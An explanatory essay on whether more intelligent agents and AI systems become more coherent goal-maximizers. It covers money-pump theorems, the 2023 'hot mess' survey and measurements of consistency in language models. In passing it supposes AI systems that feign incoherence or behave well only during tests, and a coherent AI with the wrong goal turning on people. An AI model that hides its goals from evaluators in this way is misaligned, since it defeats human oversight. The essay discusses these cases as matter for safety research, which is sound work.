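John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) if and only if its preferences obey four rules, one of which is transitivity. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends three of the four with money pumps he considers compelling. According to the coherence argument, a very capable system would not keep wasting resources, so it would come to obey the rules and behave as a maximizer.

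*AI prediction case study 5* points out that the theorem in Omohundro's version of this argument doesn't imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. Real agents can only approximate one, because the full calculation is too demanding. An inconsistent agent also loses nothing until it meets a series of trades that exploits its inconsistency. The gray jays' preferences about raisins were inconsistent by a strict standard, but wild jays rarely meet anyone who could exploit that inconsistency.

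### Does consistency imply a goal?

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), showed that any behavior at all can count as maximizing something. Take a robot that only twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot maximizes this function perfectly, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense and no reason to seize resources. The same kind of redescription made Stanovich's dinner guest look consistent.

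*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but suggests a way to exclude the twitching robot. Under this proposal, a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximizer gives a shorter way to predict what it does. "It wants to win at chess" is a short description that predicts much of what a chess program does. The twitching robot doesn't count as goal-directed because its utility function is no shorter than a list of its twitches.

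Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence arguments can make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out. She also argued that what matters is whether a system's behavior fits its own preferences, not whether an observer can invent preferences that fit. In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes this exact sequence, but if it actually prefers saving money and getting a better membership, it has a reason to change.

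Grace says that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. A later essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), describes how an attempt to repair incoherent preferences might fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular.

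Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push toward a goal without maximizing a utility function. A household robot could follow a huge number of fixed rules that usually result in a tidy house, without looking for new ways to make it tidier. Companies might prefer such systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work already deals with her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them.

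The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the coherence argument at an earlier step, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI risk often cite theorems that supposedly prove that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk ending up worse off by its own standards. Thornley examined the theorems and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, includes nothing about losses.

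His main target is completeness, another of the four rules. It says that, for any two options, an agent must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference with the extra dollar, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

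Someone could try to exploit the gap. You start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap went against your preferences, but you have lost a dollar. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, you would refuse the second swap and keep the album. He shows that the policy blocks every money pump for completeness. It also never makes you act against your preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and you can foresee the trades and your own later choices.

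*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that this version is false in general. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also finds the coherence arguments weaker than AI researchers have often presumed, and cites Adam Bales's argument that behaving as a maximizer can have large drawbacks and limited benefits. Defenders of these arguments respond that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too strict. One of the theorems does show that an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive must either maximize expected utility or follow a policy that another policy would beat.

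Other defenders argue from training instead. Developers often reward AI systems for results, and a system that wastes effort going in circles gets lower scores, so training should tend to remove the habit. Competing companies also have reasons to choose systems that get things done. This is a better argument than the one from theorems, but it depends on facts about training and markets. Animals, people and existing machines might provide some evidence about how intelligence and coherence are related in practice.

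### The 2023 survey

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (March 2023), Sohl-Dickstein argued that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Because neither intelligence nor coherence has an agreed measure, he asked 14 scientists for their judgments. All had or were working toward a PhD, and they had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most often, both.

Four of the scientists each wrote one list: machine learning models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. Together the lists contained 60 entities. Five scientists then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both listed the organisms and ranked intelligence.)

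For the intelligence question, raters had to judge an entity's capability and ignore how effectively the entity used it. The coherence question was meant to be a single question but was worded in three ways. Raters had to consider how well they could explain an entity's behavior as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function," how well the behavior fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals," and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior." For machine learning models, they had to consider behavior in use, not during training.

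Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis. He gave each of them the entities in a different random order, and nobody ranked both qualities. He then averaged the ranks.

In every category, the entities that raters considered more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. At the same rated intelligence, machine learning models ranked far lower for coherence than living creatures.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed widely. According to Sohl-Dickstein, the negative relationship between intelligence and coherence was still larger than the error bars. That is some evidence that the result wasn't due to chance, but it doesn't show that the six coherence raters were judging the same quality. He describes the survey as a pilot study based on the subjective judgments of a small group with similar backgrounds.

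The choice of entities could also have produced part of the result. Suppose that half of all organizations are intelligent and half are coherent, and that the two qualities are unrelated. If an organization needs at least one of them to become well known, those with neither will be left off the list. All the less intelligent organizations on the list will then be coherent, compared with only half of the intelligent ones. The same could be true of well-known people and machine learning models. This explanation is less likely for animals, since a scientist can think of a sea anemone even if it is neither intelligent nor coherent.

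Using the survey as reassurance about advanced AI requires four premises:

1. Smarter creatures are less coherent.
2. The trend continues beyond human intelligence.
3. The trend also holds for machines that people train.
4. Incoherent systems do not pursue goals in dangerous ways.

### Are smarter creatures less coherent?

The survey measured what people think about animals, and studies of the animals themselves show no clear trend. If coherence means consistent choices, slime moulds and worms have failed tests that starlings and mice passed, but the tests differed too much to rank the species. If it means waiting for a better reward, chimpanzees with higher general scores did better. If it means low unpredictability, no one has compared species, but people with higher reasoning scores have slightly steadier reactions. Differences between individuals needn't match differences between species,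 so these findings neither refute nor support the premise.

Some experiments did find wasteful behavior in the more capable species. Most people ignored a shortcut that every monkey used, and young children copied useless steps that chimpanzees tended to leave out. But both groups were following a familiar procedure too faithfully, which is very different from the incoherent behavior of a hot mess.

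Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that the raters may have seen a trend because people find it harder to understand the goals of intelligent creatures. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things whose purpose we can't see. Animal researchers face the same problem, as with the chimpanzee who stayed away from hidden food while a dominant male was near.

The three versions of the coherence question also describe different properties. A rater thinking about a single fixed objective might give a low rank to an animal that successfully pursues several goals, while one thinking about self-undermining behavior might rank it high. Both might rank a sea anemone high because it does so little. If raters weighted the three versions differently, that would help explain why they disagreed so much. Sohl-Dickstein recommends varying the wording in future surveys to see whether the relationship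 changes.

Raters may also have confused coherence with simplicity. Fabre's wasp was easy to predict, but she never adapted when he kept moving the cricket. A simple routine can look like the steady pursuit of a goal until something interferes with it. The AI argument depends on whether a system finds another way to reach the goal when that happens.

### Would the trend continue past humans?

Sohl-Dickstein says the trend might break down at some level of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent entity could examine its own behavior and make itself more coherent, and people may already do something like this when they form organizations with a mission. He says that if coherence and intelligence start to rise together in AI, we should take that as a warning sign.

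This is close to what Omohundro predicted for systems that can improve themselves. Animal studies can't test it, because a jay can't examine and revise its preferences about raisins. People can do this to some extent, but someone who wants to stop smoking can't simply delete the desire for a cigarette. An AI with access to its own code might find such changes easier, although Grace's example of the fruit shows that changing a preference doesn't always remove the conflict.

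The survey gives little reason to extend the trend. Organizations and people followed different trend lines, and Sohl-Dickstein suggests that companies may really be smarter or more coherent than the people in them. The difference could also be an artifact, since at least one rater put every organization above every person for lack of a better way to compare them. A line fitted to people would have predicted the results for organizations poorly, and it could be just as poor at predicting the behavior of superintelligent machines. The people on the list also covered a limited range, from about average intelligence upward, because the scientist who wrote it was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid.

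### Does it hold for trained machines?

Evolution and training could affect coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that living creatures may have ranked as more coherent than equally intelligent machines because evolution preserves greater intelligence only if it helps individuals survive and reproduce. He adds that evolution doesn't always favor coherence. A peacock's tail can help one male win mates from another even if such tails leave the species worse off.

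He also gives reasons why training might not produce a maximizer. People use most AI models for tasks that differ from their training tasks, so it may be unclear what objective a model could be maximizing. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, developers often use out-of-date data and train several interacting models together, so there may be no fixed objective even during training.

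Developers, however, can select for coherence in a way that evolution did not. A highly intelligent system that keeps abandoning its tasks is of little use, so companies have a reason to train it further or replace it. The systems that people use could therefore become both more intelligent and more coherent, even if the two qualities conflict in animals.

Some animal experiments suggest that training strongly affects behavior. Extra practice turned lever pressing into a habit in Adams's rats, while Lee and Barraclough's monkeys gave up their habits once a computer began to exploit them. In both cases, the animals' behavior changed although their intelligence presumably did not. What people have rewarded a system for may therefore predict its coherence better than its intelligence does.

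The survey's evidence on machines is also limited to models that existed by early 2023. Sohl-Dickstein wrote then that when language models behaved unexpectedly, they were almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) followed up on this impression with measurements.

### Are incoherent systems safe?

Sohl-Dickstein expects the harm from incoherent AI to resemble industrial accidents or misinformation more than a takeover by a machine with the wrong goal. Critics of his post objected that an agent can overpower a weaker one even if it is less coherent. People, for example, may be far less coherent than amoebas, but they kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without thinking about it.

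Sohl-Dickstein raises a similar problem himself. He suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly

total capability × the share of it that the agent applies coherently.

Suppose one agent has a capability of 10 and applies 90% of it coherently, while another has a capability of 1,000 and applies only 30%. Their effective capabilities are 9 and 300. If the coherent share halves each time capability rises tenfold, effective capability still rises fivefold. It stops rising only if the share falls to a tenth or less of its previous value with each tenfold rise. The survey can't show which case is closer to the truth, because it ranks the entities without measuring the size of the differences between them.

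Critics also reject the claim that most work on AI risk assumes extreme coherence. A legislature or an ordinary person with almost unlimited power could do great harm even with inconsistent goals. Grace, who doubts several parts of the argument for AI risk, still thinks people are enough like utility maximizers to be alarming.

Sohl-Dickstein expects incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development, which would help people notice the danger in time, whereas a coherent system with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on people. But a capable system could pretend to be incoherent. Varied behavior can also hide a steady goal without any pretense, as it did in the chimpanzees' competitive games.

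Lower coherence would probably make an AI of a given capability less dangerous, at least if the danger is that it pursues the wrong goal. But a more capable and less coherent AI wouldn't necessarily be safer than a weaker one.

### Brain size and play

Sohl-Dickstein proposed replacing the raters' opinions with measurements. For nonhuman animals, the encephalization quotient could serve as a proxy for intelligence, and incoherence could be measured as the share of a limiting resource, such as time or food, that an animal spends on activities not directly linked to survival or reproduction. He notes that this would require some difficult decisions, such as how to classify play.

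Play matters here because it seems to be more common in some large-brained groups. In 2001 Andrew Iwaniuk, John Nelson and Sergio Pellis compared 15 orders of mammals and found more play in orders with larger brains for their body size. The link was weak among species within the same order. In 2014 Stephen Montgomery reported that primates that spend more time playing have more brain growth after birth.

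If play counts as time not spent on survival, the comparison between orders supports the hot mess theory. Play can be dangerous. Robert Harcourt reported in 1991 that 22 of the 26 South American fur seal pups killed by sea lions in his study off Peru had been playing.

But play may also help animals learn to survive. Robert and Johanna Fagen found in 2004 that brown bear cubs in Alaska that played more were more likely to survive, and Elissa Cameron and colleagues found a similar link in wild-living foals in 2008. Healthier young animals may simply have more energy to play, so these studies don't prove that play helps. Lynda Sharpe found in 2005 that meerkats that play-fought more often were no more likely to win real fights later.

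An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this decision.

| Share of time | Smaller-brained species | Larger-brained species |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 1% | 8% |
| Other activities not linked to survival or reproduction | 5% | 3% |
| Incoherence if play counts as unrelated to survival | 6% | 11% |
| Incoherence if play counts as useful learning | 5% | 3% |

The larger-brained species is less coherent under one rule and more coherent under the other. If researchers counted only a fraction f of play as useful, the two scores in percent would be 5 + (1 − f) and 3 + 8(1 − f), which are equal when f is 5/7, or about 71%. To say which species is more coherent, researchers would have to know whether more or less than 71% of play helps animals survive or reproduce, and no study has measured anything like that.

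Exploration is just as hard to classify, because a zoo orangutan that handles every new object might be wasting its time or learning something it will need later. Using the encephalization quotient is also difficult because it ranks some species implausibly.

The test also assumes that every animal's goal is to survive and reproduce. A person who had no children and spent every spare hour on one mathematical problem would score as highly incoherent, despite being unusually single-minded.

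## What measurements on AI systems show

The 2023 survey collected opinions about machines, but researchers can also measure how machines behave, in some ways more easily than with animals. They can ask a language model (an AI system trained to predict text) the same question thirty times, each time with no memory of its earlier attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues used repeated attempts to study how AI systems fail. They reasoned that a system pursuing the wrong goal should fail in the same way every time, while a hot mess should fail in different ways.

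### Splitting error into two parts

When answers are numbers, error is the average squared distance from the right answer, and it has two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

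error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

Suppose the right answer is 50. One system always answers 60, so its bias is 10 and its variance is 0. Its error is 100 and its error-incoherence is 0. Another system answers 48 half the time and 52 the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, its variance and error are both 4, and its error-incoherence is 1. The second system is far more accurate but has the highest possible error-incoherence, because the measure depends on the kind of errors a system makes, not their size.

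Multiple-choice answers have no ordinary average, so Hägele and colleagues treated each answer as a set of probabilities for the options. In their main version,

error = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f).

Here y is the right answer, f is the answer on one attempt, and f̄ is a central answer that the researchers calculated from all the attempts with a geometric mean. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term replaces squared bias, and the second replaces variance. For a set of questions, they divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

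Repeatability is the animal measure most similar in form to error-incoherence. Both are shares of a total, and both can change when the amount of scatter stays the same. But repeatability compares individuals with each other and doesn't need a right answer. The variance in error-incoherence is more like an animal's unpredictability, though not quite the same. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers introduced each question with ten different sets of sample questions, with three attempts for each set. Biologists would subtract an animal's responses to a known change like this before calling the remaining variation unpredictability.

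### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each question or repair at least 30 times.

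For the software repairs, the researchers compared attempts by which automatic tests they passed. Two different programs that passed the same tests counted as the same outcome, much as an animal that always reaches the food has an outcome entropy of zero even if it takes four different routes. This version of the measure doesn't penalize a system for using different methods.

On every task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

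Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's errors less consistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons longer on some attempts because it has already run into trouble. Averaging several attempts also reduced variance, as theory predicts, but a system acting in the real world often can't undo an action and try again.

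Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence also fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but the Llama 3 family did not.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function, in this case a four-variable function shaped like a long, narrow bowl. The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 20,000 example paths. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so error-incoherence rose. The researchers conclude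 that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

The variance in this experiment came only from the different starting points. The models always produced their most probable next output, so repeating a starting point always led to the same path. This makes the experiment most like a test of Nagel's plasticity, the ability to reach a goal from different starting points. The larger models did better by that standard, but they had learned only to copy an optimizer's steps, whereas an animal in a maze is rewarded with food for reaching the goal.

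### Disputes about the measure

Critics objected that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the everyday sense. A system with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 is hardly ever wrong, yet its error-incoherence is 0.999. A program that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. Bias also doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. A small model may make the same mistake every time because it doesn't know the answer.

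Randomness can also be part of a good strategy. In the chimpanzees' game, a perfect mismatcher would choose at random, picking the right-hand option three times out of four. If researchers scored each choice against a single correct answer, this player would look highly incoherent even though its strategy was the best possible.

The researchers replied that they had deliberately separated the kind of error from the amount. They argued that powerful systems will still make some errors, and that it would be better if those errors came from variance, because a wrong goal would then be less likely to persist from one attempt to the next. Consistently deceiving people to achieve a goal would show up as bias. This reply is reasonable for failures that a test can detect, but a system that behaved well only during tests would show neither bias nor variance.

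They also agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, while the revised paper says this of their failures instead. The revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent," but still presents the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like models pursuing goals nobody trained them to have. That is a big extrapolation from these experiments, since a model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually isn't trying to achieve anything by it.

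Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more specific problem. Suppose a model gives the right answer in a share g of its attempts and its most common answer, right or wrong, in a share m. When each attempt is a single letter, the main version of the measure is roughly

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) ÷ (1 − g).

If the most common answer is the right one, m equals g and the score is about 1, no matter how rarely the model makes a mistake. Graham and colleagues made up some sets of nine answers and scored them with the original code.

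| Pattern of the nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One right, eight giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| Four right, the rest split three and two between two wrong answers | 0.997 |
| Three right, three for each of two wrong answers | 0.940 |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, but the one that is usually right scores eight times higher. Hägele and colleagues also used a version based on squared differences between probabilities, which has the same problem because it would give these two models scores of 0.89 and 0.11.

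The same thing happens with whole sets of questions. Suppose a weak model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 50. Its error-incoherence is about 10 ÷ 60, or 0.17. A stronger model answers 90 of the questions correctly 95% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other ten. Its error-incoherence is about 4.5 ÷ 14.5, or 0.31. The stronger model changes its answers less often but looks more incoherent, because steady errors make up a smaller share of its total errors.

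Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at the same question gave different answers. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three families, so the larger models' answers were more consistent. Greater accuracy may explain much of this, since a model that is nearly always right can't often give conflicting answers. Animal researchers have the same difficulty when they compare species on tasks with right answers.

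This reanalysis weakens the claim that larger models are less coherent, but it did not retest the link between longer reasoning and lower coherence, which Hägele and colleagues consider their most robust finding. It also reused the answers from the original experiments, which took place in the summer of 2025, so the results may not hold for the much more capable models released since then.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

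Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested choice consistency, as zoologists have done with jays and monkeys. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property." They repeated each comparison and swapped the order of the options, then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

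P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

This equation predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Circular preferences also became rarer with size, appearing in less than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes in the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate utilities from the models' internal activity, which they compare to findings in other species.

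These results suggest that more capable models make more consistent choices, the opposite of what the hot mess theory would predict. However, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues' monkeys drank the juice they chose, while a language model doesn't receive what it chooses. Its answers may partly repeat rankings common in its training text. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

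Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference. Graham and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ariba Khan and colleagues that repeated a comparison between the lives of people from different countries but added a neutral option. GPT-4o chose the neutral option every time. They also cite work by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, who found that a model's stated preferences don't predict its behavior on real tasks.

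In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers a better version of A to B, as it normally should. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
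|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best, so consistency did not simply rise with size. Each version had only 20 trials against each alternative, and the test was strict enough that a single changed answer could turn a pass into a failure. Still, this kind of noise doesn't easily explain why reasoning helped so much.

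Ajayi and colleagues found that switching reasoning on made preferences more consistent. This doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that errors were less consistent when models reasoned longer, because that finding came from comparing longer and shorter attempts and concerned only the makeup of the errors.

### Using ability to reach a goal

A consistent set of preferences doesn't show how hard a system will work for what it prefers. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given:

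goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers separately tested how well each model could estimate a block's height, then calculated how tall a tower it should be able to build. Suppose random choices give towers that average 15 centimeters, and a model measures well enough to average 17. If its towers actually average 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

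The researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in a similar order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about them.

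The animal measure closest to Everitt and colleagues' is persistence, such as the time a hyena spends working on a box. Their measure has the advantage of separating effort from ability. Clark and colleagues couldn't tell whether their ostriches were unable to turn the disk or uninterested in the lettuce. But a hungry hyena already wants the meat, while the models got their goal from an instruction. They may also have had competing aims from training, such as keeping answers short, so a model that took few measurements might have been pursuing one of those.

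Persistence can be misleading in models as well as in animals. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, and researchers who only counted measurements would mistake this for effort. Adams's overtrained rats likewise kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

These tests showed no clear relationship between a model's capability and how goal-directed it was, but eight models are too few to rule out a trend. Another test varied a language model agent's environment, much as an experimenter might block an animal's route. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but that irrelevant cues resembling a goal affected its behavior.

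### Repeated attempts at easy questions

A very capable model can still be unreliable on simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times.

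The usual score is the share of correct attempts. The researchers also calculated the chance that four attempts drawn from the six would all be correct. A model that gets a question right five times out of six scores 83% on the first measure but 33% on the second, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the mistake. To pass a whole group, a model must be right on four attempts at each of the four variants, or 16 attempts in all.

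The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but passed an average of 85.8% of groups. If their errors were scattered evenly, with a 3% chance of failure on every attempt, they would pass only 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶). A model that always failed the same 3% of questions, each in a different group, would pass 88%. Much of the shortfall could therefore come from consistent failures on particular questions rather than answers that change between attempts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

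In the closest animal result, Audet and colleagues found that birds that had solved a problem once nearly always solved it again. But those birds could remember their first success, whereas a language model starts afresh each time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had already failed, which makes models in general look less reliable. They kept only questions that at least three of four people solved, and people answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time. Each person answered a question only once, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than models.

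### Contradictions after narrow training

Graham and colleagues also tested newer models on questions where a sensible system has little reason to contradict itself, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked a model each of 175 questions 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. They then calculated the entropy of the answers across these positions, the same measure used earlier for rodents' escape paths. Researchers can count a rodent's turns directly, but this method relies on the second model to classify which answers conflict.

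The 16 standard models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, were very consistent. Their average entropy was equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions per question. This is weak evidence that they are coherent in general, because many questions had clear answers that developers train models to give.

Versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on a narrow kind of material were much less consistent. One version, trained to write insecure code, spread its answers across the equivalent of about 2.4 equally common positions. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary material into the training restored consistency in two other versions, but the researchers tried this only a few times.

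The insecure-code version also got worse at arithmetic word problems, falling from 94% to 78% correct, so lost ability might explain some of its contradictions. But most of the narrowly trained versions contradicted themselves more than the original did, even though they solved these problems about as well. Training can therefore make a model less consistent without noticeably reducing its ability. In Adams's rats, by contrast, extra training made behavior more rigid.
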